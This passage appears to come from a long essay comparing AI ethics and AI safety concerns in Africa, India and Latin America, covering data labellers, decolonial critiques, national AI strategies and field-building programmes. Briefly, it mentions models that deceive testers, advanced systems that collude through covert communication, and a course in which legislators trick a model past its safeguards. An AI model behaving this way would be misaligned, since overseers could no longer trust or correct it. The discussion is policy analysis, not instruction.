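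| Model safety test | Does the detector stop harmful text, and can users get round it? | A reworded request still produces abuse | The workers |
| Decolonial analysis | Who gains, who decides what counts as toxic, and why is the work in Kenya? | Low pay, weak labour protection and a client that can move the work elsewhere | Whether the detector works |

In the first row, an auditor would find the labellers and their wages only by tracing the data back to its source. The ethics camp has long counted exploited labour among AI's harms, so a decolonial analysis mainly adds the explanation that companies can cut costs by moving work to places where colonial rule left people poorer and labour law weaker. A safety tester's results can show that a detector works well for users, but they don't include the people whose health was harmed in making it.

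### Who benefits

Kenyans also gain from this work, or at least lose when it disappears. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after a contract with Meta ended, as Capital FM reported in *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Some Kenyans want much more work for foreign clients. allAfrica's *Kenya: Remote Work 2.0* (2026) presents such work as a possible export industry covering software, accounting and research. Mohamed and colleagues themselves call data labelling a complicated case because it brings flexibility and economic development as well as low pay.

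A deal can benefit both sides and still exploit one of them. Suppose OpenAI had employed 100 labellers at $2 an hour, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Doubling their wages would have cost another $400,000 a year, while Microsoft was reportedly considering an investment of $10 billion. The labellers earned so little because they had few alternatives, and the client could have afforded more. Kenya would have trouble fixing this alone, though, since a company facing higher wages in Nairobi can hire in Kampala. So the first premise is persuasive for labour if it means the gains are very unequal, but not if it means Kenya would be better off without the work.

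The premise is weaker for data. Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, and the ethics camp has complained since *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that too little of it comes from poor countries. Health records may fit the premise better. In *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?* (Radiya-Dixit and Christin, 2025), a Nigerian researcher in Namibia, identified by the pseudonym Kwali, says that American agencies fund much of Namibia's public health data and know more about it than any other organisation. For minerals, researchers have linked AI to mining in Congo and southern Mexico, but the same metals go into phones and cars, so AI companies are responsible for only part of the demand.

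### Where the camps are and what they call harm

The second premise is mostly true. AI Now, DAIR and the Center for AI Safety are American, and the exceptions, such as Concordia AI in Beijing and Research ICT Africa in Cape Town, are less well known abroad. *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* (Roche, Wall and Lewis, 2022) found voices from the Global South largely absent from the policy documents it examined.

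An institution's location is a less certain guide to its idea of harm. DAIR's founder, Gebru, was born in Ethiopia, and her best-known paper discusses people in the Maldives. Even so, American categories can hide a problem. An auditor who tests hiring software for bias by race and sex, as American law would suggest, could miss caste discrimination in Chennai. Kwali also described European-style data protection as "a Global North agenda pushed on the South". Kwali cares about privacy too, but for siblings, a mother and neighbours as well as the individual.

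Latin American writers take this further. Quijano thought that most non-Western cultures accept that reality is diverse, and that their picture of the whole therefore "requires the idea of an 'other'". Paola Ricaurte, who works in Mexico, argues that a world organised around data imposes "ways of being, thinking, and feeling" on people. If they are right, adding caste to an American checklist would not be enough, because the people the software affects should help decide what goes on the list.

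The third premise fits the safety camp's central fears less well. An engineered virus would kill people in Nairobi as well as in San Francisco, no matter where the person who first worried about it worked. Location could still affect which warnings receive attention. Mohamed and colleagues ask why Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became an international scandal only after its work touched Western elections. They say it tested its tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection there was weaker, before using them in the United States and Britain. Only the Nigerian work fits that order, because the American election and British referendum that made the company notorious took place in 2016, but their question about attention is still a good one.

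### Whether "colonial" describes or compares

Couldry and Mejias write that they use "colonialism" as the name of something real, "not as a metaphor". They define it by its long-term function of taking resources, making the taking seem normal and so supplying capitalism with new fuel. They concede that the methods, intensity and scale have changed.

This definition leaves out much of what people usually mean by colonialism, including conquest, settlers and foreign government. It also stretches the idea of taking, because a woman in Lagos who uploads a photograph still has it, unlike a farmer who loses a field. Couldry and Mejias would answer that the real loss is people's space to be themselves without constant monitoring. That is a serious harm, but the word "surveillance" already covers most of it. Radiya-Dixit and Christin note a different objection from some decolonial scholars, who insist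 that decolonisation has to mean returning stolen land. A broader use of the word makes that demand easier to forget.

Coloniality is easier to defend as a plain description. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many data labellers live in former colonies. That alone proves little, because most poor countries are former colonies. But American companies need labellers who read English, and many Kenyans read English because Britain ruled them. Colonial rule therefore still affects who does this work, and one can accept this without thinking of Sama as an empire.

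At a Data Labelers Association event in February 2026, a speaker named Angela compared the labellers' situation to rule by the Imperial British East Africa Company, which governed what is now Kenya before the British government took over in 1895. She told the labellers that they were again working under a company: "We are just products, part of their operation."

Her comparison captures how little say the workers have, but Kenya now has its own courts and an elected government rather than a colonial administration. In April 2026 its labour court ruled in favour of 187 former Facebook moderators who had sued Meta and Sama, according to Ground News' *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026). The government's interests differ from the workers', and competing for contracts puts it in a weak position. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court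 Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

### Chinese and Indian companies

The data colonialism thesis has always applied beyond the West. Couldry and Mejias list Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and the taxi company Didi alongside Facebook and Google, and in Couldry and Mejias (2022) they present the concept as covering China, North America and Europe. Chinese-owned companies have also relied on Kenyan labour. Hellerstein (2023) reported in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that TikTok moderators were making demands alongside moderators who had worked for Meta and on ChatGPT.

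China calls itself part of the Global South, which irritates some Africans. Palesa, a South African at a government research organisation, said "their Global South and our Global South is not the same" when discussing China's role in laying Africa's internet cables. She thinks the EU, the United States and China all push South Africa around, but that only China also claims to be "one of you".

India is harder to classify as exploiter or exploited. Britain colonised it, and its workers label data for American clients. But the Indian government runs Aadhaar, a vast biometric identity system that critics say lets the governing elite exploit poorer Indians. A Bengaluru company that pays villagers to label images for a Californian customer has less power than the customer but more than the villagers. Carmo, a Black Brazilian interviewee, made a similar point about Brazil, saying that Black Brazilians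 have more in common with India's lower castes than with São Paulo's white elite.

The argument can include such cases if it is about powerful people and places rather than the West. The second premise then applies to safety institutes in Beijing as well as Berkeley. But the more unevenly the benefits and burdens fall within each country, the less we can infer from a researcher's country about whose harms they will notice.

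### The dispute over "Global South"

The American activist Carl Oglesby used the phrase "global south" in a 1969 essay against the Vietnam War. The phrase later spread because it sounded less insulting than "Third World" or "developing countries". Radiya-Dixit and Christin, both at Stanford, studied what AI ethics researchers mean by it.

The two researchers looked for people whose biographies, posts or publications combined a phrase such as "AI ethics" with one such as "Global South", "decolonial" or "non-Western". They contacted 60 people and interviewed 20, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Six interviewees worked at institutions in the United States, three in India, two each in Brazil, Germany and South Africa, and one each in Canada, Ecuador, Ghana, Ireland and Namibia. Fifteen had doctorates, and all 20 spoke English. The researchers then compared the interviews with what the interviewees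 had published online in English.

Some interviewees used "Global South" for a set of regions, others for poorer countries or for places with a colonial past. Radiya-Dixit and Christin identified four stereotypes that often come with the term: that these countries are all alike, that they are behind in inventing and regulating AI, that their people don't understand technology, and that they are mainly a market for products from elsewhere. Hakim, an Ethiopian in Europe, recalled a panel whose moderator kept asking about AI rules "in Africa", as though more than 50 countries had one policy. Diego, a Black Brazilian, said that when police face recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, commentators blamed Brazilian incompetence and said Brazil should learn from American police, instead of asking whether police should use the technology at all.

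Eighteen of the 20 had used the term in their own published material, only two of them in an openly critical way. The remaining two of the 20 wrote "non-Western" or "developing countries". These counts don't show how common the term is in AI ethics, because using it was one way to qualify for the sample. The contrast between private doubt and public use is more informative. Gabriela, a researcher in Latin America, called it "mostly a term used by the Global North in the Global North" and said it made little sense when she gave talks in Spanish. She uses it in English papers because reviewers expect her to explain why work on her country matters, which they don't ask of Americans writing about the United States. Sid, a South Asian academic in North America, thought this pressure was easing.

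Funding adds to the pressure. Ayanda, who teaches in South Africa, said that researchers with grants from technology companies want to keep them happy, and that foreign development agencies bring their own priorities. A local funder, for instance, might ask how AI could help communities cope with climate change, since the largest emitters are not in Africa. Hakim described a team in Mali that built translation software with its own communities but failed to win a grant meant for such groups, while a researcher from London got money from the Gates Foundation to collect the data. The study concludes that American funding and publishing keep the United States at the centre of AI ethics, even when the subject is other countries. Participants were chosen partly for their interest in global politics, so their accounts are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how widespread it is.

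Aida, a Black Ethiopian in North America, said nobody in the Global South would naturally come up with the term "Global South". Yet officials in India, Brazil, Ghana and Uganda have used it to demand a place in AI policy. "Majority World" and "Global Majority" emphasise numbers and strength, but Palesa said she rarely heard "Global Majority" in South Africa and associated it with scholars who had moved north. Radiya-Dixit and Christin expect any replacement to pick up the same stereotypes in time. Their policy brief, *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), recommends naming particular countries and communities, connecting them through specific ideas such as anti-caste principles, and funding research through local universities and community organisations.

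### How far the criticism cuts across the camps

Most of these critics are much closer to the ethics camp. Radiya-Dixit and Christin presented their study at AIES, one of that camp's two main conferences, and recruited interviewees through its publications. Mohamed and colleagues spend most of their paper on biased decisions, labour, testing software on vulnerable people, and unequal influence over policy. Couldry and Mejias come from media studies and mainly demand limits on data collection. None of them says much about models that deceive their testers or help someone build a weapon. In practice, they ask the ethics camp to widen its work and the safety camp to take up a different subject.

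Decolonial critics could press the safety camp harder on control, its own subject. Mohamed and colleagues quote the investor Kai-Fu Lee's prediction that most developing countries will have to become economic dependents of China or the United States, whichever supplies their AI. A health ministry in that position may be unable to correct or stop a system that its hospitals rely on. This isn't loss of control in the safety camp's sense, because engineers abroad could still intervene, but that may not reassure the ministry.

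The Kenyan labellers' campaign is distinct from the Anglophone dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. The association's demands concern pay, health and contracts. When Angela listed the opponents in Nairobi, she named Apple, Meta and Gemini, Google's AI model, but no ethics or safety researchers.

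## How African, Indian and Latin American policymakers rank development and risk

Policymakers in Africa, India and Latin America often start from what AI could add to the economy. Kenya's government, for example, wants more business from technology companies, while the country's data labellers want better terms from them. Policymakers' main disagreement may therefore be over how cautiously to adopt AI. If so, people who worry about biased software and people who worry about uncontrollable machines would be on the same side, since both want governments to spend time and money on safeguards.

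### African speeches and strategies

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined how African governments present AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by the African Union and ten states (Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana, Rwanda, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Morocco and Uganda). They also read AI strategies or policy frameworks from the African Union and thirteen countries (the same states except Uganda, plus Benin, Egypt, Mauritania and Senegal).

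Iluobe and Selvan thought the statements too few and too varied for software to sort reliably, so they read every document and scored it by hand. For each strategy they recorded four things:

- **Tone:** enthusiastic if officials treat AI as an opportunity, instrumental if they treat it as a tool that needs managing, and cautious if they want to restrain it.
- **Development emphasis:** how far officials expect AI to transform the economy and public services.
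- **Safety:** how prominent ethics, governance and the management of risk are.
- **Framework depth:** how specific the plans are about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

They used the speeches and statements to sort governments into three groups: "development champions" say little about risk, "governance advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine ambition with some attention to risk.

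They also divided safety concerns into proximate and structural risks. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. Structural risks are slower or further off and include power concentrated in a few companies or states, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

All fourteen strategies scored high on development. Nigerian officials, for example, link AI to their goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwandan officials want their country to become the continent's AI hub. Safety scores varied much more: two strategies scored high, five medium-high, one medium and six low. The risks that officials did discuss were nearly all immediate, which Iluobe and Selvan attribute partly to such risks being easier to act on. A faked recording of a candidate has an obvious victim,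 and most states already have some law or office that can deal with it. Officials would find it much harder to turn a worry about concentrated power into a specific rule.

### Kenya and Morocco compared with Côte d'Ivoire

| | Kenya | Morocco | Côte d'Ivoire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of strategy and statements | Instrumental | Cautious | Enthusiastic |
| Development, strategy | High | High | High |
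| Development, statements | High | Medium | High |
| Safety, strategy | Medium-high | High | Low |
| Safety, statements | Medium-high | High | Low |
| Group | Governance advocate | Governance advocate | Development champion |

Kenyan officials list data colonialism, lost jobs and the power of platforms among the problems they must govern, all of which would interest the ethics camp. Moroccan officials have said more than any other African government about the dangers of advanced AI, which is closer to the safety camp's subject. Iluobe and Selvan nevertheless put both governments in one group and Côte d'Ivoire's government, which says little about either kind of danger, in another.

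The coding scheme partly guarantees this result, which looks like good support for a division between adoption and caution. The safety score combines ethics with every other kind of risk. A government worried only about bias in lending and one worried only about rogue AI could both score high, so the scores could not have revealed a division between ethics and safety even if one existed.

They also do not show that enthusiasm for development reduces caution. Every strategy scored high on development, so there is no group with less enthusiasm for comparison, and Nigeria's strategy scored high on both development and safety. Ten of the governments and bodies appear in both collections. Four of them (Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia) scored lower on safety in their statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher. Officials may be more optimistic in speeches than in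 strategies. But each government has only about three statements, so a single speech could change its score.

Iluobe and Selvan don't report whether a second reader would have given the same scores, and one score is hard to reconcile with their description. They name Ethiopia among the countries that concentrate on adoption, yet its strategy scored medium-high on safety, above that of South Africa, which they describe as more concerned with governance. They also scored no country outside Africa. Japan's AI law, which aims to make Japan the friendliest country for AI, would presumably also score high on development and low on safety. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first.

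Their expectations come partly from the safety camp. They thank people at a 2026 effective altruism conference and use "cause prioritisation", that movement's term for deciding which problems deserve resources. Their finding that African governments neglect structural risks may be a little too strong. They count concentrated power and dependence on foreign technology as structural risks, and Kenya's concerns about platforms and data colonialism seem to fall under these.

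### An African definition of AI safety

African researchers had already proposed a broader use of the word "safety". *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety as covering security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks. Its 25 contributors come from quite different parts of the field. They include Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, whose criticism of the ethics camp's usual topics came up earlier, and a researcher from an Oxford programme on the governance of advanced AI.

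Most of the examples Segun and colleagues give are present harms. Activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will use face-recognition cameras in Bulawayo to watch opponents, and police in Uganda have credited such cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects. OpenAI closed accounts that were using ChatGPT to write comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. Segun and colleagues also worry about dependence on foreign infrastructure, and cite Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres.

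The definition does not quite fit these examples, because it refers to the risks of frontier models, and a facial recognition camera in Bulawayo can work without a frontier model. But a narrower definition would have excluded some of the harms that African researchers can already document.

Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 percent of the African states measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose five remedies:

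1. policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
2. an African AI safety institute
3. public education about AI
4. an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
5. a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

None of the five is specifically about loss of control, though the institute could study it. The agenda therefore combines the two camps' concerns more in its definition than in its programme.

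The African Union's strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in 2024, groups the risks differently again. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes four categories: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias and leaked data, structural risks, and risks to African values. The structural risks are unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI, so the term overlaps only slightly with Iluobe and Selvan's use of it. The environmental category reflects a history of pollution from mining in Congo and oil in Nigeria, mostly by foreign companies.

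### Model risks and deployment risks

Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa sits on the technical committee writing Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which depend on who uses it and where. A model's ability to help make a biological weapon is a model risk, while a deployment risk might be a credit-scoring system that shuts out street traders because they have no payslips. She argues that AI safety institutes concentrate on model risks and so miss much of the harm in Africa.

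Her argument depends on the institutions around the software. Suppose a government uses the same welfare software in two countries, and it wrongly cuts off a widow's pension in each. In one country she can appeal to a court or a data protection authority, or take the story to a newspaper. In the other, the office has no appeals process and the nearest lawyer is a day's journey away. The mistake does far more damage in the second country, even though the software would get the same result in a laboratory test. Publishing a transparency report would help little if nobody there had the power to act on it.

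Orembo's description fits South Korea's institute fairly well, but Japan's also covers fairness and privacy, and Singapore's government has had models tested for cultural stereotypes. Her categories overlap, too. She cites a UN scientific panel that found translation systems rendering "antibiotics" as "insecticides". This is a weakness in the model itself, which a laboratory could easily find by testing the right languages.

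She comes closer than any African government to the American complaint about distraction, since she thinks one set of risks gets too much attention and another too little. But she calls the frontier risks legitimate and wants African countries to build their own capacity to test frontier systems. Iluobe and Selvan want more attention to long-term danger, which conflicts with her view less than it seems to, because they are addressing African governments and she is addressing the institutes and the UN. All three want Africans to take part in testing AI and setting its rules, and none of them treats the risks they emphasize less as a waste of money.

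Delegates at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, made similar points. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places own the infrastructure, the evidence about its risks comes from those places too. Both complaints are about who decides, and someone in either Anglophone camp could agree with them.

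### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The subject of the main series of international AI summits has changed from catastrophe to economic benefit. Even their names show the change.

| Date and place | Name | Main text or result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Park, Britain | AI Safety Summit | Declaration on the risks of the most capable models |
| May 2024, Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and voluntary safety commitments from companies |
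| February 2025, Paris | AI Action Summit | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026, New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Declaration on access, skills, growth and trusted AI |

In the Bletchley declaration, 28 countries, including Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Governments outside the rich world were therefore willing to endorse the safety camp's main concern when Britain put it on the agenda, though signing required very little of them.

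New Delhi hosted the first summit of the series in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers affordable computing, open-source software, scientific research, training, energy efficiency and wider use of AI. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. The section on secure and trusted AI recommends voluntary measures by industry and technical solutions, and mentions "potential security aspects" without naming any. The declaration does not mention discrimination or surveillance either, so the change of subject left out the concerns of both the safety and ethics camps.

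The official list has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. A later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, thought the wide support was a bad sign. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* quotes her telling the news agency AFP that if the United States would endorse this agenda after refusing in Paris, it was one "that is AI-industry approved". Her institute belongs to the ethics camp, but a safety researcher could have made the same objection.

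The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift away from "theoretical hazards". The Indian hosts were continuing a change that the French and American governments had already begun. At the earlier summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The preference for adoption over caution is therefore not unique to the Global South.

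### India's governance guidelines

India's domestic policy covers more risks than the summit declaration does. A committee appointed by the electronics and information technology ministry in July 2025 produced the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November. The guidelines set out seven principles, or sutras, including "Fairness & Equity", "Safety, Resilience & Sustainability" and "Innovation over Restraint". Under the last, responsible innovation should come before cautionary restraint, "all other things being equal".

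Taken literally, that condition makes the principle rather weak. A risky system and a safe one are not equal in other respects, so the principle would only settle ties. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary for the public, omits the condition from its key takeaways and says that India prioritises innovation over restraint.

The committee listed six risks: malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. "Systemic" here means disruption from concentrated markets, unstable geopolitics or changing regulation, a different meaning from the one in the EU's AI Act. The committee also singled out children, whose attention is exploited by recommendation software, and women, who are the main victims of sexual deepfakes.

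A short section of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* deals with loss of control. The committee wanted people to be able to review and override AI at critical points. In high-speed share trading, for example, software acts faster than any supervisor can, so the committee suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits instead. This is loss of control in a fairly ordinary sense. Elsewhere, the committee considered advanced systems that might invent covert ways of communicating and work together, which is much closer to what the safety camp fears.

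The committee saw no need yet for a separate AI law. It relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, but recommended checking those laws for gaps. For example, Indian law forbids doctors to reveal the sex of a foetus because some families abort girls. Software that reads medical images could also reveal it, so the committee wanted the law reviewed. An American audit would probably miss this danger, as well as caste bias in hiring software.

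The committee also expected some spending to both promote adoption and reduce risk. By August 2025, India had made more than 38,000 graphics processors available at subsidised prices. Start-ups can use them to build products, and the committee noted that developers also need computing power to test safety and representative Indian data to test fairness.

### Brazil's bill and Peru's law

Brazilian legislators gave more prominence to protection from AI. The first aim in the English text of *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) is to protect fundamental rights. The Senate approved a revised version in December 2024.

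Under that version, a company's obligations depend on the risk. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) lists high-risk uses including self-driving vehicles, water and electricity supply, university entrance examinations, policing and health care. These would require an assessment of the algorithm's effects. The bill would ban systems of "excessive risk", including autonomous weapons and software that manipulates people subliminally.

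These tiers have no separate category for catastrophe, though a power supply failure could be catastrophic. The closest equivalent is the treatment of general-purpose models. DataGuidance (2024), a legal information service, reported that the Senate committee's draft gave such models extra duties based on "systemic risk", which the committee defined by a model's impact on individual and social fundamental rights. EU legislators tied the same phrase to the most capable models, which let the drafters of the code of practice treat discrimination as optional. Large-scale discrimination would plainly count under the Brazilian definition. An engineered virus would also count, but a regulator would have to infer this from the fact that it would violate the right to life.

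The Chamber of Deputies has not yet voted on the bill. The Chamber's leaders planned a vote for 27 May 2026, but TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) blames political deadlock, disputed provisions and the election calendar for repeated delays. By October, deputies had 37 other proposals to consider alongside it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs* (2026), the columnist Matheus Leitão accuses a group of deputies aligned with the big technology companies of delaying both this bill and a competition bill in the name of free speech.

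This dispute fits a division between adoption and caution better than one between ethics and safety, although some opponents seem more interested in protecting platforms than in developing Brazil. Meanwhile, Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine has issued new rules that leave the final decision on a diagnosis to the doctor and forbid AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient.

Peru ranked its priorities in almost the opposite order. In July 2023 it enacted a short law to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. The law's principles include privacy and risk-based standards of *seguridad* (safety or security), but nothing about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Neither country's legislators framed the choice as one between present and future harms.

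### Whether safety is a luxury

Many of these priorities rest on the argument that a poor country should get richer first and worry about the dangers of advanced AI later. On this view, the country has little money and few trained officials, and its people need clinics, schools and electricity now, while the dangers of advanced AI may never arrive. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, expressed the feeling behind this argument when he said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

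Iluobe and Selvan reply that disinformation, abusive surveillance and job losses have already reached Africa, so waiting does not postpone them. They also argue that the choice between safety and opportunity is partly artificial, because technology companies influence which problems governments take seriously. They add that delay narrows a government's options, since a country that has built its public services around a foreign system will find it hard to change the terms.

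The first reply works for present harms. Suppose a health ministry buys translation software for rural clinics. Checking that it does not confuse antibiotics with insecticides is part of the cost of useful software, just as testing the brakes is part of the cost of a bus. It makes little sense to call the test a luxury, because skipping it would save a little money and might undo the benefit the ministry was paying for.

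It works less well for loss of control, because deepfakes in Nairobi are not evidence of whether a machine will escape its developers' control in California. If one did, an official in Nairobi could have done little to prevent it. A poor country's best reason for not spending much on this danger is therefore that it lacks influence over the laboratories, not that its people are too poor to care.

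Supporters of more preparation answer that unprepared countries will be hurt first. The UN panel that Orembo cites found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South because of weaker institutions, limited local infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. This finding is stronger evidence for more severe harm than for earlier harm. Harm from a new product often appears first where most people use it, which may well be in a rich country. But a country with few hospital beds would suffer more from an engineered virus wherever it was released, and a country with one fragile payment system would suffer more from a cyberattack.

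Much of the useful preparation would also help with development. Disease surveillance catches ordinary outbreaks, and a backup for the payment system is useful in any power cut. The luxury argument is strongest against specialised work, such as a separate laboratory in each African country to test frontier models for deception. Orembo makes nearly the same point herself and proposes a single institute under the African Union, through which countries could share the cost and the few experts available.

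## How Anglophone safety and ethics groups spread to other countries

An African Union institute like the one Orembo proposes would need specialists in advanced AI. Many of the Africans now preparing for such work take courses and fellowships that foreign donors fund. The safety camp calls this field-building, which means deliberately growing a research or advocacy community through courses, fellowships, grants and local groups. The ethics camp does something similar. If field-building spreads each camp's ideas abroad, it might also spread the division between them.

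### From a first course to a ministry

A typical recruit starts with an online course or a campus group. A fellowship then pays the most promising students to do research under a mentor, and some of them later win a grant to start an organisation. Once the organisation has a reputation, its staff advise ministries, regulators or international bodies.

In 2025 AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group, taught 40 people from six countries, of whom 22 finished. Some of the participants' projects looked promising, but the group had no money to continue them. AI Safety Hub Nigeria plans to open hubs at four to six universities in its first year. It also plans to help students apply to programmes abroad, such as MATS in Berkeley and ERA in Cambridge, though if this works, some of the best students may leave Nigeria.

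Fellowships cost far more than courses. The Cooperative AI Foundation funded one in Cape Town and ran it with AI Safety South Africa, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, lists the cost of a place as about $20,500, nearly half of it for the stipend.

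The later steps also depend on grants. CAIRN's *Centre for African AI Risk and Governance* asks donors to support the founder of a new organisation for six months, during which he or she would hold a roundtable with ministry officials. CAIRN had not yet decided whether to register in Rwanda, South Africa or Kenya, or to operate under an American or British sponsor.

### The ILINA Program and AI Safety Asia

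Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers. He studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge. LawAI's page *Cecil Abungu* lists both algorithmic discrimination and the governance of catastrophic risks among his subjects.

The money came from the safety camp. Open Philanthropy, an American funder with close ties to effective altruism, recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship for students from Anglophone Africa on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. ILINA has asked donors to fund $12,000 stipends so that Africans can move into work on existential risk.

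The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended a later grant of $369,000 to ILINA from the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn. Evaluators on a separate "Fairness Track" recommended $79,000 of that sum. They included Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who had studied how rarely the two camps engage with each other.

ILINA's research agenda has also changed. In 2025 ILINA invited fellows to study how to prevent large biological attacks and how to make governments in the Global South "more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI. This was a fairly direct attempt to win local support for a foreign priority. The later agenda, "ILINA 5.0", covers seven subjects, including African policymaking, the influence of EU law on poorer countries, and tests of whether people can misuse AI for surveillance and censorship.

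Under the new agenda, fellows who study threats to the Global South should still look particularly for harms that would not occur without frontier AI, which would exclude most of the face-recognition cameras in Bulawayo. Those who advise African governments should do so in line with "AI safety objectives". ILINA seems to have widened the range of subjects it studies more than its purpose. It does not explain the change, so the cause could be the fellows' own interests, the funders' interests or both.

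AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, mixes the two sets of concerns more thoroughly. In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (2025), its co-founder Lyantoniette Chua describes a plan to begin in Southeast Asia and build links between generations, disciplines and regions. The organisation's course for legislators, *Building National Capacity*, covers bias, misinformation and manipulation, and has the legislators try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

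AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026* proposed a 55-minute session for ministers on how governments could respond together to emergencies such as deepfake fraud, cyberattacks or damage to critical infrastructure. Indonesia's deputy digital minister agreed to speak, and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, agreed to give the keynote. A safety fund called AISTOF offered the full $100,000 in funding. AI Safety Asia had therefore reached the last step of the path within two years, with an Asian agenda.

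### The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris grew out of EffiSciences, a French association that reached more than 1,000 students in two years and steered more than 30 towards careers in AI safety. CeSIA lists Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie as its first executive director and Florent Berthet, who had co-founded and run the French effective altruism organisation, as head of operations.

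CeSIA started in the spring of 2024, and its donors have included AISTOF, Tallinn's fund, Longview Philanthropy and the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden. Ségerie teaches AI safety at the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective universities. CeSIA prefers to explain the risks using failures that researchers have demonstrated, rather than theoretical arguments such as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

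CeSIA's staff soon helped draft the EU's code of practice and advised the French government on its national body for evaluating AI. The OECD's page on *Charbel-Raphael Segerie* lists him among its contributors, and Segerie (2026) describes himself as an official evaluator of manipulation risks under the code. CeSIA also initiated an international call for "red lines" in AI, as its *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* explains, and Russell's speech in New Delhi later built on this campaign.

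People in France then began spreading AI safety ideas to other countries. CeSIA's founders had created ML4Good, a ten-day course in technical AI safety, and the European Commission has paid for some of the courses. One in Brazil in July 2024 started or revived four safety groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil. Ideas that began in Oxford and California thus reached São Paulo partly through Paris, and the people who now spread them are not all Anglophone.

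### How the ethics camp recruits

The ethics camp has no equally standard path. Timnit Gebru and Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI in 2017 because the main AI conferences had so few black researchers. The organisation holds workshops at those conferences and mentors graduate school applicants. It helps people enter AI research of any kind, so its members may work on bias in hiring software, medical imaging or alignment.

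Gebru opened DAIR, an American institute, in December 2021 with money from American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford. Its fellows can work from their own countries. One of the first, Raesetje Sefala, used satellite images to study how apartheid's segregation persists in South African townships.

Foundations also support digital-rights groups that long predate the current concern about AI. iAfrica reports that the German foundation Volkswagen Stiftung is giving €1.87 million to a project on African AI governance that runs until March 2030. A research centre in Bremen leads the project, and its partners include press-freedom groups in Nigeria and Ghana. Oxford, where much of the safety camp's thinking began, also has an Institute for Ethics in AI that takes fellows from abroad. One is Angela Oduor Lungati, a Kenyan who already ran the civic technology organisation Ushahidi (*Angela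 Oduor Lungati joins the Accelerator Fellowship Programme*).

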